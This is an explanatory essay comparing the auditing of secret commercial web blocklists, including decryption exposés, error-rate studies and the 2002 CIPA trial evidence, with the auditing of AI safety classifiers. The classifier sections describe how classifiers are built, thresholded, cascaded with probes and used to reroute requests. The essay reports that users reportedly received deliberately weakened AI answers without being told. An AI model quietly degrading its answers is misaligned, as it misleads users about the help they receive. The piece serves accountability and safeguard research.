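# Auditing secret content filters: commercial blocklists and AI safety classifiers

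## What is a blocklist, what is an AI safety classifier, and what would it mean to audit one?

A web filter is a program that blocks certain web pages. Schools, libraries, employers and some governments install them. Hall, Aaron and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* that state censors can buy a commercial product and pick broad categories to block, such as gambling or pornography. The industry calls these products filtering software, and critics call them censorware. Each one relies on a blocklist, a list of web addresses or words to block, usually sorted into categories. The companies that compile blocklists have mostly kept them secret, and outsiders have been trying to find out what they contain since the mid-1990s.

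AI companies now run similar filters, called AI safety classifiers. These are models that score a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, for forbidden content, so that the system can block it, reroute it or flag it. Such classifiers can matter a lot. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Approved organizations can get Claude Mythos, while the general public gets Claude Fable, which is the same model with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Outsiders see little of how companies build and tune these safeguards. Did three decades of investigating blocklists make filter makers answerable to anyone, and what does that history imply for outside checks on AI classifiers? The answer depends a lot on how the two kinds of system work.

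### How a web filter works

One of the more detailed public descriptions of the filtering business came from a lawsuit over the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which required libraries to use filters in order to receive certain federal money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, which ruled on the law in 2002, heard evidence about four filtering products then in use in public libraries.

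Blocklist makers first collected addresses by typing key words into search engines, following links from web directories, reading lists of newly registered domain names, buying lists from third parties and mining their customers' access logs. Crawling software then followed the links on those pages, usually a few levels down, and other software scored the pages it found. Simple scoring software searched for key words, while more elaborate versions gave weights to words and their positions, and learned the weights from documents that people had already sorted. Blocklist makers were therefore using machine learning well before chatbots became a concern.

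People then reviewed the pages. *Cyber Patrol* (Getgood, 2002) describes this work from the perspective of the brand's manager at its maker, SurfControl. A team of about ten parents and teachers spent a minute or less on a pornographic page and sometimes ten minutes or more on one about intolerance. Reviewers often classified a whole site by its home page, and that classification applied to every page under it. The district court found that N2H2's filter, Bess, classified all of Salon.com, a news and culture site, as "Sex, Profanity" because the site ran a regular column on sexual issues.

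The reviewers sorted addresses into categories devised by the company, with 30 to 40 categories in each of the four library products. Three of the makers had lists of between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses. Makers typically encrypted the finished list before sending it out, so that the program on a school's server could look up an address but the school's staff could not read the file. The school was the deployer, the body that installs a filter and chooses its settings. It chose which categories to block and could add or remove single addresses. A user who requested a blocked page saw a notice that it was blocked. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods* (Master and Spafford, 2026) describes authorities that instead hide the block by making the connection appear to fail, so that users blame the network.

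The maker decided which pages counted as "Tasteless", and the library decided whether to block that category without being able to see which pages were in it.

Filters have since grown, and machine learning now does some of the sorting. Netskope's *Category definitions* describes a database of about 300 million addresses, which a machine-learning system sorts and the company updates several times a day. Databases of this size usually do not fit on the customer's device, as text/plain's *Web Category Filtering* (2025) explains. Microsoft still has human teams inspect sites alongside its automated analysis. Securly, which sells filters to schools, lets a student through to an unknown site on the first visit while a large language model examines the page and assigns a category. Its blocklist is therefore partly a record of a model's past decisions. Some makers attach a confidence score to each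 decision. GFI Software's *URL classification process for the GFI WebMonitor WebGrade database* describes a default of blocking at a score of 70 or above. A customer who blocks gambling sites only above 95 will see few false alarms but will let many gambling sites through.

### How an AI safety classifier works

An AI classifier starts from a classifier policy, the written rules that define what it should treat as forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method and calls the policy a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful topics, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications. The paper treats the harmless entries as essential because they keep the classifier from refusing too much.

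The developer next turns the rules into examples. These can be labeled real conversations, but Sharma and colleagues mostly used machine-written ones. A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote queries across all the categories in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translated and paraphrased this material to produce more examples, and added machine-written attempts to get around the safeguards. Outside contractors supplied ordinary harmless text.

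The team used these examples to train two classifiers, both adapted language models. One scores the incoming request. The other scores the answer as the main model produces it. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, given the text so far. If that probability passes a threshold, the system stops the answer midway.

To choose that threshold, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks while holding wrong blocks under fixed limits, for instance 5% of single-turn queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The choice has a large effect on refusals. Their prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it also had a narrower policy and better training data, so the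 improvement was not due to the threshold alone.

Newer systems run classifiers in a chain to save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a check that uses very little compute runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The first check is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the internal activations of the model it guards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a comparable design for Google's models, with two thresholds that determine which cases go to a language model that uses more compute. An outside auditor who received only the probe could not run it, because its inputs come from the model it guards.

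Designers choose separately what the system does after a high score. It can refuse, hand the request to a weaker model, or let it pass and flag it for later review. Fable usually reroutes the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users then see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable launched in June 2026, users could get deliberately weakened answers on AI development work without being told. Anthropic's help page now includes a narrow set of such tasks among those that should lead to a visible switch.

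### What an outsider could read

Anyone who obtains a blocklist in readable form can count its entries and check whether a particular newspaper or clinic is among them. A classifier's file consists of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether a given question about vaccines will pass. The only way to find out is to run the classifier on that question, and the number of possible questions is unlimited. The classifier's policy is readable, but it describes what the developer wanted. The trained model can be stricter or laxer than the policy, and an audit would largely have to establish where it is stricter and where it is laxer.

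Even when the developer hides nothing, a classifier has no list of blocked requests to read. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier with open weights, which anyone can download and test as often as they like on their own machine. The classifier's constitution has 46 files and 2,940 subcategories.

What an auditor can examine also depends on where the filter runs. The blocklists of the 1990s and early 2000s were generally stored on the customer's machine, encrypted, but a patient programmer could decrypt them. Most AI classifiers run on the company's servers, so outsiders get only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. Inside access means access to any of the list, policy, training data, thresholds, logs or weights. Web filters now differ less from AI classifiers in this respect, since the large category databases have moved to servers too.

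Blocklists and classifiers are also corrected differently. A filter maker can unblock a single site by deleting its entry from the blocklist. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts how staff had to rewrite the constitution, produce new training data and retrain the classifier to stop Fable 5 from blocking so many harmless biology questions. Those changes affected how the classifier treated a vast number of requests at once, and nobody could list them all.

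### Two ways to count mistakes

A filter overblocks when it blocks material that its own stated rules allow, and underblocks when it lets through material that those rules forbid. A filter with broad rules can therefore block many useful pages without overblocking. Either error is easy to eliminate if one ignores the other. The district court imagined a filter that blocked only one pornographic site, which would never overblock, and one that allowed only the *Sesame Street* site, which would never underblock.

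The definition of a false positive can change without much notice. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks out of caution, and counted these blocks as false positives. In September, writing about Fable 5.1, Anthropic defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, that definition would exclude blocks made as part of a deliberate safety margin.

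People who agree on the rules can still report very different error rates for the same filter, depending on which measure they use. The false positive rate is the share of permissible items that the filter blocks. Another measure is the share of blocked items that should have passed. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the rest. Its false positive rate is 0.5%, but about 84% of its blocks are wrong (4,995 of 5,945).

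| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permissible | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The maker divides 4,995 by 999,000 and truthfully reports an error rate of 0.5%. A critic divides the same 4,995 by 5,945 and truthfully reports that 84% of blocks are wrong. The gap arises because harmful requests are rare. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then

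share of blocks that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

If 10% of requests were harmful, the same filter would make 95,000 right blocks and 4,500 wrong ones, and the critic's figure would fall from 84% to below 5%. A figure from one group of users is therefore little guide to another group unless it is reported with the share of harmful requests. A biology student who wants to know how often the filter will block her harmless requests needs the 0.5%, while a teacher deciding whether a block notice is evidence that a pupil was seeking something harmful needs the 84%.

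The terminology is confusing. The district court used "rate of overblocking" to mean the share of blocks that are wrong. If a system labels 100 pictures as dogs and 20 of them show other animals, that rate is 20%. AI companies often publish a different figure, such as the share of all traffic that a safeguard stops, which Cunningham and colleagues report as 0.05% of queries. Another is the share of sessions in which a safeguard triggers, which was under 5% in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These figures count right and wrong blocks together. In the worked example, the share of traffic stopped would be 0.59%, and a reader could not calculate either error rate from that number alone.

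### What accountability requires

A filter maker is accountable for a wrong block if someone outside the company can find out about it, someone can judge it, and the judgment has consequences. In practice, some of these conditions hold without the others, so it helps to ask about each separately.

To find out what a filter blocks, people need to be able to notice a block and have some way to investigate further. According to the district court, in 2002 only the filter makers had the complete lists, and customers and site owners could only test addresses one at a time.

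Judging a filter takes a standard and somebody competent to apply it. Getgood said that SurfControl published its category definitions but not the sites in them, and that the market, if anything, decided how much accuracy was enough, since parents could try the product for 14 days and buy something else if they disliked it. David Forsyth, another participant at the workshop, objected that it is easy to see whether a dishwasher has cleaned the plates but difficult to tell whether Cyber Patrol works. Forsyth seems right, at least for the errors that matter here, because a parent on a two-week trial will come across only a tiny fraction of the list.

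An audit might lead to a corrected entry, a lost contract or a court order. But a site can also stay blocked even after a researcher exposes the block and everyone agrees that it is bad. A blocklist's maker can also quietly fix an entry after a complaint, which helps that site's owner, but other people still don't know how many similar entries remain.

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of outside scrutiny. In research, investigators pick their own question and method, and the maker has no duty to respond. In an audit proper, an independent examiner tests a particular system against a stated standard and reports whether it passes. Certification adds a body that vouches for the result, so a school board or regulator can rely on it without repeating the work. Milo Medin, also at the workshop, said he did not run his own experiments to settle highly technical matters, because third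 parties do such lab tests. But a filter's certificate can go out of date quickly. Netskope changes its database several times a day, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of the model's launch.

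## How did researchers read the secret lists, and what did they find?

A filter that runs on a customer's own computer has to decrypt its blocklist to look anything up, so whatever it needs to do that must be on the computer too. Between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, a handful of people, most of them unpaid and opposed to filtering, found it and read the lists. They could see the maker's entries and the category assigned to each one, but not why or when a reviewer had added an entry.

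### The first readers

CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the "Keys to the Kingdom" Port* (1996), by the journalists Brock Meeks and Declan McCullagh, was the first exposé of what filters blocked. They had readable copies of the lists used by Cyber Patrol, CYBERsitter, Net Nanny and SurfWatch. They wrote that a stranger in a Washington bar had handed over the disc. The source was Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who stayed anonymous for years before coming forward. Finkelstein recounts this in *Plea For A DMCA Exemption*, a filing to the Librarian of Congress.

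Meeks and McCullagh picked out entries that had no obvious connection with pornography and asked the organizations concerned for comment. Cyber Patrol's list had 4,800 websites and 250 newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the time. Among them were newsgroups on gay journalism and on losing a pregnancy, an archive about censorship, and the page of a local gun-rights group. CYBERsitter blocked the National Organization for Women (NOW). These examples prove that such entries existed, but they can't be used to estimate how common they were, because Meeks and McCullagh did not draw a sample. They agreed that the lists included a great deal of actual pornography.

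Cyber Patrol blocked some sites unintentionally because it cut off the ends of the addresses it stored. An entry ending in "~cyb", aimed at a gay video site, also blocked an online high school at "~cyberhi" and 16 other accounts beginning with the same letters. A similar entry aimed at one page on the occult blocked 23 accounts at Carnegie Mellon University, including one about Pittsburgh radio stations.

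Cyber Patrol had an oversight committee that met every few weeks to set policy but never saw the blocklist. The Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation had a representative on the committee, but the organization learned from reporters that the product blocked gay political and journalism newsgroups.

The makers replied very differently. Susan Getgood of Cyber Patrol promised to look into specific sites and pointed to an appeals process, though she defended classifying an animal-rights site's picture of a mutilated monkey as a "gross depiction". Brian Milburn, president of CYBERsitter's maker, Solid Oak Software, told NOW "tough". He said most customers held traditional family values and that the product filtered anything to do with sex, which he said included sexual orientation. If those were the product's rules, blocking gay-rights pages was not overblocking in the strict sense. Customers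 could object to the rules but could not check which sites the company had applied them to.

Bennett Haselton, who ran the anti-filtering group Peacefire, wrote a program in 1997 that decrypted CYBERsitter's list. *Censorware battle heats up; CyberSitter blacklist now public* (McCullagh, 1997) reported that the list was public by April of that year and described Milburn as known for threatening journalists with prosecution and blocking critics' websites. For example, Solid Oak added *Time* magazine's entire domain to the list after the magazine wrote about CYBERsitter's blocking of a gay-rights group, according to *A Critique of Filtering* (Haselton, 2002).

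Haselton also explained why he focused more on lists than on keyword filters, even though keyword filters produced more absurd results. When a filter blocks a page because of a stray phrase, its maker can say that nobody could have predicted the mistake. The company has less excuse for a mistaken list entry, because it controls the list and supposedly checked each site before adding it.

### Testing a maker's claims

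X-Stop's marketers made a much stronger claim than their competitors, saying that its list contained only material that was obscene under the Supreme Court's test. In *The X-Stop Files*, Finkelstein pointed out that this could hardly be true of a list of any size. Material is not legally obscene until a court finds it so, and that finding depends partly on local community standards, which no web-crawling program could apply.

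Finkelstein decrypted the list in September 1997 at the request of a member of a citizens' group in Loudoun County, Virginia, whose public library was about to install X-Stop. Wallace reported in a companion article, also called *The X-Stop Files*, that X-Stop blocked Quaker, free-speech and gay sites. The examples were selective, but one Quaker page is enough to disprove a claim that every entry is legally obscene. Finkelstein kept decrypting updates for the lawyers who challenged the library's policy in court. People For the American Way's *Virginia Parents Ask Court to Stop Loudoun County Library's Internet Censorship* lists Kentucky's state tax forms and Yale's graduate biology program among the blocked pages in the plaintiffs' evidence.

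Later that year Finkelstein, Wallace and others formed the Censorware Project, and Finkelstein supplied the decrypted lists for its reports. The project's *Blacklisted by Cyber Patrol* (1997) examined over 100 blocked sites from a list that had by then grown past 50,000 entries. It used two criteria: a block should describe the site's content accurately, and it should not cover one site because of what is on another. The website of Ada, Michigan, failed the first criterion because Cyber Patrol listed it under full nudity and sexual acts, though the site was about local politics.

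Failures on the second criterion affected far more pages. At one internet provider, the Censorware Project found 45 customers' sites blocked because two of them were explicit. At another, 50 websites were blocked, apparently because they shared an IP address, and the investigators found no sign of explicit material on any of them. Cyber Patrol blocked one site with 1.4 million pages under every category it had. The Censorware Project also reported that an AIDS support newsgroup was filed under violence or profanity and under sexual acts.

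The project had unaffiliated journalists verify its list of blocked sites before publication. Their check was evidence that activists had not invented the blocks, but weaker evidence that the blocks were wrong. Several Peacefire volunteers helped prepare the data, so the project and Peacefire, the two main groups of critics, were not independent of each other.

### Putting a number on the errors

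None of these reports gave an error rate. In early 2000 Haselton tried to measure one, first for X-Stop and then for I-Gear, a filter owned by the software company Symantec. The I-Gear announcement appears in McCullagh (2000), *I-Gear blocking software blacklist cracked and available online*. The decrypted list had 437,000 entries. Haselton took from it the first 50 working student pages at American universities (addresses ending in .edu) that I-Gear had put in its "Sex/Acts" category, and judged 38 of them (76%) to be obvious errors. Slashdot's *Symantec Tries to Censor Criticism* reports an error rate of 68% for the similar test of X-Stop.

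Haselton, a declared opponent of filtering, judged the pages himself. He has said that researchers with opinions should design experiments so that their opinions cannot affect the result. This experiment did not fully meet that standard, because it had no second judge and no written test for an "obvious" error. But he published the 50 addresses, and some are easy to judge. I-Gear blocked a Spanish description of a milking machine, a page written entirely in Latin, and volumes 4 and 6 of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, while allowing the other volumes. Even a biased judge would have had to be wrong about many pages like these for the correct result to be acceptable for Symantec.

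The sample is a bigger problem because it wasn't random. It consisted of the first 50 working pages, and neighboring entries on a list can be there for the same reason, such as one careless reviewer or one bad automated search. The sample size is not so bad for a result this lopsided, although one Slashdot reader complained that 50 pages were too few and that direct marketers want 10,000. If the pages had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 86%.

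The 76% also applies only to student pages, a narrow slice of the list, and isn't representative of I-Gear as a whole. Student pages are mostly harmless, and a filter could classify them very badly but classify commercial pornography quite well. Haselton's announcement did not report how many of the 437,000 entries were student pages, so nobody could use it to work out an overall error rate. Another Slashdot reader reasonably defended the choice of student pages, arguing that schoolchildren are likely to need university pages for their homework, which makes the figure relevant to schools.

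Slashdot suggested in its own summary that the filter stopped users from seeing three ordinary university pages for every offensive one, which the data didn't show. Haselton had counted entries on a list, and people don't visit them all equally often. If pupils tried to open the 12 correctly blocked pages a hundred times as often as the 38 others, most of the blocks they met would be correct.

### What only the whole list could show

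For the Cyber Patrol audit of March 2000, Eddy Jansson in Sweden and Matthew Skala in Canada worked out the format of the list, counted its entries and compared two versions. The list had 52,315 entries in April 1999 and 79,899 in February 2000. About 90% of the entries were in at least one of the categories for nudity and sexual content. Jansson and Skala suspected that an automatic crawler had found most of these. Each of those categories gained some 25,000 entries in ten months, while no other category gained more than 859. Several of the small categories still grew about as fast in proportion to their size.

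Four of the most contentious categories on Cyber Patrol's list (intolerance, cults, extremism and sex education) had 1,008 entries in total, at most 1.3% of the list. Jansson and Skala saw no clear political agenda, and noted that high-profile feminist and gay sites were mostly absent. But they objected to particular entries, including a research center opposed to nuclear proliferation that was listed as extremist. The free-speech organization NCAC looked at the whole industry and concluded that makers' political attitudes did show in their blocking decisions. Both conclusions may be right, since CYBERsitter and Cyber Patrol had very different owners and customers, and Cyber Patrol may have cleaned up its list after four years of criticism.

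Jansson and Skala could not read the whole list exactly, because Cyber Patrol stored parts of each address as short numerical codes. They recovered the originals by guessing likely names and checking whether the codes matched. Several names can produce the same code, so some of the recovered addresses were probably wrong. The researchers also checked only a small part of the list by hand.

#### Stale addresses

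As many as half of the numerical internet addresses on Cyber Patrol's list no longer led back to a registered name, which Jansson and Skala took as evidence that the company seldom removed old entries. A working web server can lack such a name, however, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers also found that some blocked pages had disappeared and others had moved to addresses the filter didn't block.

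Old entries inflate the list size that a maker advertises, and they can also block harmless sites, because domain names change hands and the new owner can inherit the block. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later checked the history of six domains that the filter SmartFilter had wrongly classed as pornography and whose names suggested they might once have hosted it. It found that three of them had. An auditor who finds a harmless page on a blocklist therefore can't always tell whether the reviewer made a mistake or the page was explicit at the time and nobody checked it again.

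#### Hidden categories

Finkelstein's most interesting discovery was an undocumented category called "LOOPHOLE" in the decrypted list of N2H2's filter, BESS. Customers could not switch it off. It contained sites that offer anonymous browsing, translate pages, or rewrite their text as a joke, as well as Google's stored copies of web pages. N2H2 blocked these sites, none of them pornographic, because each can display a page from another site under its own address, and a filter that checks only addresses would let that page through.

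Translation sites posed a real problem for N2H2. As the court in the library case later explained, blocking them also blocks a vast amount of innocent material, while leaving them open lets users reach almost anything. But a library that had chosen to block only pornography was also blocking translation sites, and had not been told.

Finkelstein's argument that nobody could have found this category without reading the list seems slightly too strong. Haselton also knew that filters blocked translation services, and a tester who switched off every category and still met a block could have guessed that a hidden one existed. But the tester would have needed to suspect it first, and would not have learned what else was in the category.

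Jansson and Skala found three Japanese sites in a "reserved" Cyber Patrol category that even an administrator could not turn off. Cyber Patrol also listed Peacefire's website under all twelve ordinary categories, including alcohol and tobacco. Peacefire published ways to disable filters, so a filter maker could have had a reason to block its site, but it was false to describe the site as being about satanism, gambling and nudity. A user who only ran into a block would have seen little of this.

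### When government lists came out

Some states keep lists of their own. In March 2009 WikiLeaks published more than 2,000 web addresses that it attributed to Australia's communications regulator, whose list mainly targeted child abuse images and other illegal material. A Queensland dentist's website was among them. Stephen Conroy, the communications minister, denied that this was the official list, but later accepted that the regulator had listed the dentist's site and said that criminals had hacked it. If so, the entry was probably correct when the regulator added it but became wrong once the dentist regained control of the site.

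The Finnish programmer Matti Nikki reconstructed part of a secret blocklist kept by the police by testing which addresses were blocked, and published the results in 2008. Nikki said that most of the sites he found showed legal adult pornography. The police then added his website to the list. They had an argument for doing so, because a published list of child abuse sites shows people where to find them, but the block also hid the main public criticism of the list from Finnish readers.

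Germany's review board for media harmful to young people gave filter makers its list of web addresses in coded form. In 2014 an anonymous person computed the codes of known addresses and looked for matches in the list, much as Jansson and Skala had done, then published about 3,000 of the listed addresses. Many of the sites no longer existed.

Volunteers are badly placed to audit lists of suspected child abuse sites, because opening the sites to check them may be a crime. Haselton could open 50 student pages and report what was on them without that risk.

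### What the makers did about it

Filter makers usually corrected errors that had received publicity. Jonathan Wallace wrote an angry letter to complain that Cyber Patrol had blocked the pages of his book on internet censorship. His *CyberPatrol* quotes the reply, which admitted the error and promised to lift the block. Within days of the 1997 report on Cyber Patrol, the Censorware Project found that most of the sites named in it were unblocked. Eight or ten were still blocked, and the company had not reviewed the hundreds of newsgroups. James Tyre, the project's lawyer, said Cyber Patrol had also blocked some sites again after promising to unblock them.

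A few corrections were very large. The Censorware Project's *Cyber Patrol and Deja News* (1998) reports that Cyber Patrol unblocked two collections of personal pages that it had blocked whole, one of 50,000 pages and the other of more than a million. It refused to unblock Deja News, a searchable archive of 250 million newsgroup messages, because some of the groups met its criteria for blocking. The Censorware Project replied that nobody would throw out an encyclopedia over its articles on sex, and collected accounts from lawyers, programmers and editors who relied on the archive. In this case, the company gave its reason publicly, so people could dispute it.

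Finkelstein summarized the pattern as "alacrity varies with publicity". Haselton had the same experience. Companies generally fixed problems as soon as he reported them, and he then had to find more.

Filter companies responded more harshly to decryption programs than to lists of examples. The Independent reported that I-Gear's maker faxed Peacefire's internet provider to demand the removal of a link to the blocklist, and told Peacefire to take down the decryption program, which Haselton refused to do. Mattel, which then owned Cyber Patrol, obtained a court order against Jansson and Skala. In Linux Today's *Cyber Patrol sues codebreakers*, Haselton objected that the press had described their program as a tool for getting around the filter, when its main purpose was to let customers see what the product blocked. The program also revealed administrators' passwords, so Mattel's complaint had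 some basis.

In *Joint Reply Comments*, Burt (2003) argued on behalf of three filter makers that research based on decryption had "played no meaningful role" in court cases, journalism or legislation, and that researchers could learn what they needed by querying the filters. The first claim is hard to accept, because the 1996 exposé was journalism based on decrypted lists and Finkelstein's lists supplied evidence in the Loudoun case. The second is more plausible, since Finkelstein himself acknowledged that testers could find plenty of wrong blocks without decrypting anything. He wanted the lists mainly to find structural faults such as the "LOOPHOLE" category.

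By then the lists were also becoming too long for anyone to read. Finkelstein (2002), in *Reply to NTIA request for censorware comments*, wrote that no single person could examine a complete list in a reasonable time, and that the legal risk kept him from publishing one so that others could share the work. At a minute per entry, I-Gear's 437,000 entries would take one person about three and a half years of full-time work. N2H2's database, with four million entries by 2003, would take more than thirty. Finkelstein did not try to read it, and in a 2006 filing, *Censorware Exemption Reply Comment*, he said he had given up decrypting blocklists.

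## How can a filter's errors be measured without seeing its list?

A tester who can't read a blocklist can still request web addresses through the filter and note which ones it blocks. A computer can do this for hundreds of thousands of addresses, so the hard part is deciding which ones to try. Testers have picked pages by hand or with search engines, drawn them at random from a search engine's index, and taken them from logs of requests made in libraries and schools. Testers using these methods have reported error figures from 0.07% to 81% for a single filter, Cyber Patrol. Testers' bias explains little of that range.

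### Picking the test pages

In 1997 the librarian Karen Schneider led a nationwide team that tested 13 filters. The team began with about 100 questions that a library user might ask, according to *Internet Filters* (2001), the National Coalition Against Censorship's survey of filter tests. Some were meant to confuse a filter, such as a request for a picture of the Enola Gay or a question about how beavers make their dams. Schneider built a test set of 240 addresses from the results. With only two of its sexual categories switched on, Cyber Patrol blocked 5–10% of the good sites, depending on the tester, and let through about 10% of the pornographic ones.

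Difficult cases are good for finding faults, but the resulting error rate depends mostly on how difficult they are. In 2001 the magazine *Consumer Reports* tried 53 legitimate sites with "serious content on controversial subjects", and AOL's Young Teen setting blocked 63% of them. Nobody could conclude that AOL blocked 63% of the legitimate web. Even supporters of filters got high figures this way. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Internet Filters*, a later edition of the same survey, recounts a 1998 test by David Burt, the advocate of filtering, who was an expert witness for the Loudoun County library. Cyber Patrol blocked 40% of the sites that Burt had selected as not obscene, several of them about sex education. (The library used a competing product, X-Stop, so a poor result for Cyber Patrol did not hurt his side.)

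To avoid hand-picking sites, Bennett Haselton of Peacefire tested the first 1,000 working .com domains in the official register. His *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs* (2000) reported the share of each program's blocks that were wrong: 82% for SurfWatch, 81% for Cyber Patrol, 34% for SafeServer, 27% for Bess and 20% for AOL, though the AOL figure came from only five blocked sites. But his sample came from the start of the alphabet, an unusual part of the web full of businesses like a-1janitorial.com and a-1radiatorservice.com that presumably wanted to come first in directories.

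Cyber Patrol blocked 121 of the domains. Haselton set aside 100 with empty pages as "under construction" and judged 17 of the other 21 to be errors. Leaving out the empty pages was reasonable, but the error rate depends heavily on that choice. It would be 14% if all 100 were correct blocks and 97% if all 100 were mistakes.

Publishing a test set also makes it unreliable for later tests, because filter makers can correct their errors on it. Haselton released his SurfWatch results in August 2000, so other filter makers could see which domains he was using. He tested Bess in September on a somewhat longer list and again in October. By then its maker, N2H2, had corrected every error up to the 965th domain and none from the 1,196th onward. Haselton concluded that N2H2 had corrected errors only among the first 1,000 domains, so he used the next 1,000 for Bess.

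Filter makers' own lookup pages could also mislead testers. In November 2000 Peacefire reported that Cyber Patrol blocked the websites of several political candidates. When the journalist Lisa Bowman asked the company about it, a spokesperson sent her to its search page, which listed none of the sites as blocked. Bowman then downloaded the latest blocklist and tried the sites, and the filter blocked them.

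### How strictness changes the answer

A filter can do well or badly on the same pages, depending on its settings. The best evidence is a study that Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues did for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organization, and published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2002. They searched for information on 24 health topics as a teenager might, and also for pornography. They then tested filters common in schools and libraries on the resulting sites, with each filter set to three levels of strictness.

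KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) found that at the mildest settings, the filters blocked an average of 1.4% of the health sites and 87% of the pornographic ones. At the strictest settings, they blocked 24% of the health sites and 91% of the pornographic ones. The report concluded that filters could block pornography without much harm to health research, but only if schools and libraries avoided the most restrictive levels.

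These figures are averages, and the rates differed widely between topics. For sexual health, the filters blocked nearly 9% of sites at the least restrictive setting and about half at the strictest, according to The Advocate (2002). The blocked pages included one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on sexually transmitted diseases and one from the Food and Drug Administration on birth control. The 1.4% figure also applies only to the least restrictive setting. California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* reports that only one of 20 school districts and library systems in a survey had chosen that setting.

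### The rival experts of 2002

In the trial over the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania weighed several competing measurements of filter errors and found flaws in all of them. Chris Hunter, a graduate student who testified for the libraries' side, and Chris Lemmons of eTesting Laboratories, who testified for the government, both built their test sets mainly from search engines and directories. To find pages that a filter might block by mistake, Lemmons searched for terms such as "breast feeding" and "anal cancer". The judges gave both studies little weight because the pages were neither random nor typical of what library users visit. A few months later, Beeson, Hansen and colleagues (2002) complained in *Plaintiff’s Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* that N2H2 was still citing eTesting's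 work as proof of its filter's quality.

Ben Edelman, a Harvard student who also testified for the libraries' side, set out to find as many wrong blocks as possible and did not estimate their rate. In *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman*, he explains that he looked for disagreements between the filters and Yahoo's web directory, which anyone could inspect and help correct. If Yahoo listed a site under Government and a filter listed it under Sex, the filter had probably made a mistake. Edelman ran more than 500,000 addresses through four filters between February and October 2001 and found 6,777 that at least one of them blocked. N2H2 blocked 4,961 of these, Websense 2,188, Cyber Patrol 1,982 and SmartFilter 1,590. The blocked addresses included a Christian orphanage in Honduras and a site about bad breath, which all four filters classified as sexual or adult material. Edelman saved copies of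 the pages, usually within hours of testing them, so that others could check his work.

Joseph Janes, a professor of library science, then drew a random sample from Edelman's list, and his team judged 474 of the 699 sites they reviewed (68%) to be useful in a public library. The procedure favored approval, because two "yes" votes were enough to approve a site, while a single "no" sent it to a second round. Being useful to a library is also a different test from fitting a filter's category definitions. The court still concluded that at least a few thousand of the blocks were wrong by any of the proposed standards. That seems right, because more than 2,000 wrong blocks would remain even if half of the approvals were mistaken.

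Edelman published his list in October 2001. By the following March, Cyber Patrol had unblocked almost 93% of the pages it had blocked, while N2H2 still blocked 55% of those it had blocked and Websense 76%. The court made its own error by treating Cyber Patrol's corrections as an admission that 93% of all 6,777 pages, or 6,302, had been wrongly blocked. Cyber Patrol had blocked only 1,982 of them, so its corrections covered about 1,840 pages.

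The court also reasoned that because Edelman had tried only 500,000 of the roughly two billion pages that search engines could index, the total number of wrong blocks must be many times the number he found. That is very likely true, but nobody could say how many times, because he had searched where he expected to find errors.

### What library users ran into

The judges thought more highly of studies based on library logs, because library users had chosen the pages, so no expert could bias the selection. Cory Finnell, a consultant for the government who had earlier spent more than a year building a reporting tool for N2H2, reviewed the blocked sites at three public libraries. He counted 53 errors among 836 sites blocked by Cyber Patrol in Tacoma (6.3%), 27 among 185 blocked by Websense in Westerville, Ohio (14.6%), and 87 among about 1,600 blocked by N2H2 in Greenville, South Carolina (5.4%).

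The district court accepted these rates only as minimums. Users knew the filter was there and might have avoided borderline sites. Finnell had not saved the pages, and when lawyers showed him harmless sites he had counted as correct blocks, he could only answer that the sites must have changed. The judges also objected that he had counted each site once, however many times people requested it, which reduced 2,812 blocked requests in Tacoma to 895 sites. This objection is weaker than the others, because counting each site once drops repeated requests for both wrongly blocked sites and pornographic ones, and so could have raised or lowered the error rate.

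David Biek, the head librarian at Tacoma's main branch, had done a similar study of the same filter with the same categories switched on. He drew a random sample of 786 from 3,733 blocks in October 2000 and found that 2% were wrong by Cyber Patrol's definitions and 4% by the library's own policy. Finnell's figure for Tacoma ten months later was about three times Biek's 2%. Neither man had saved the pages, so nobody could tell whether the filter had become worse or Finnell was a stricter judge.

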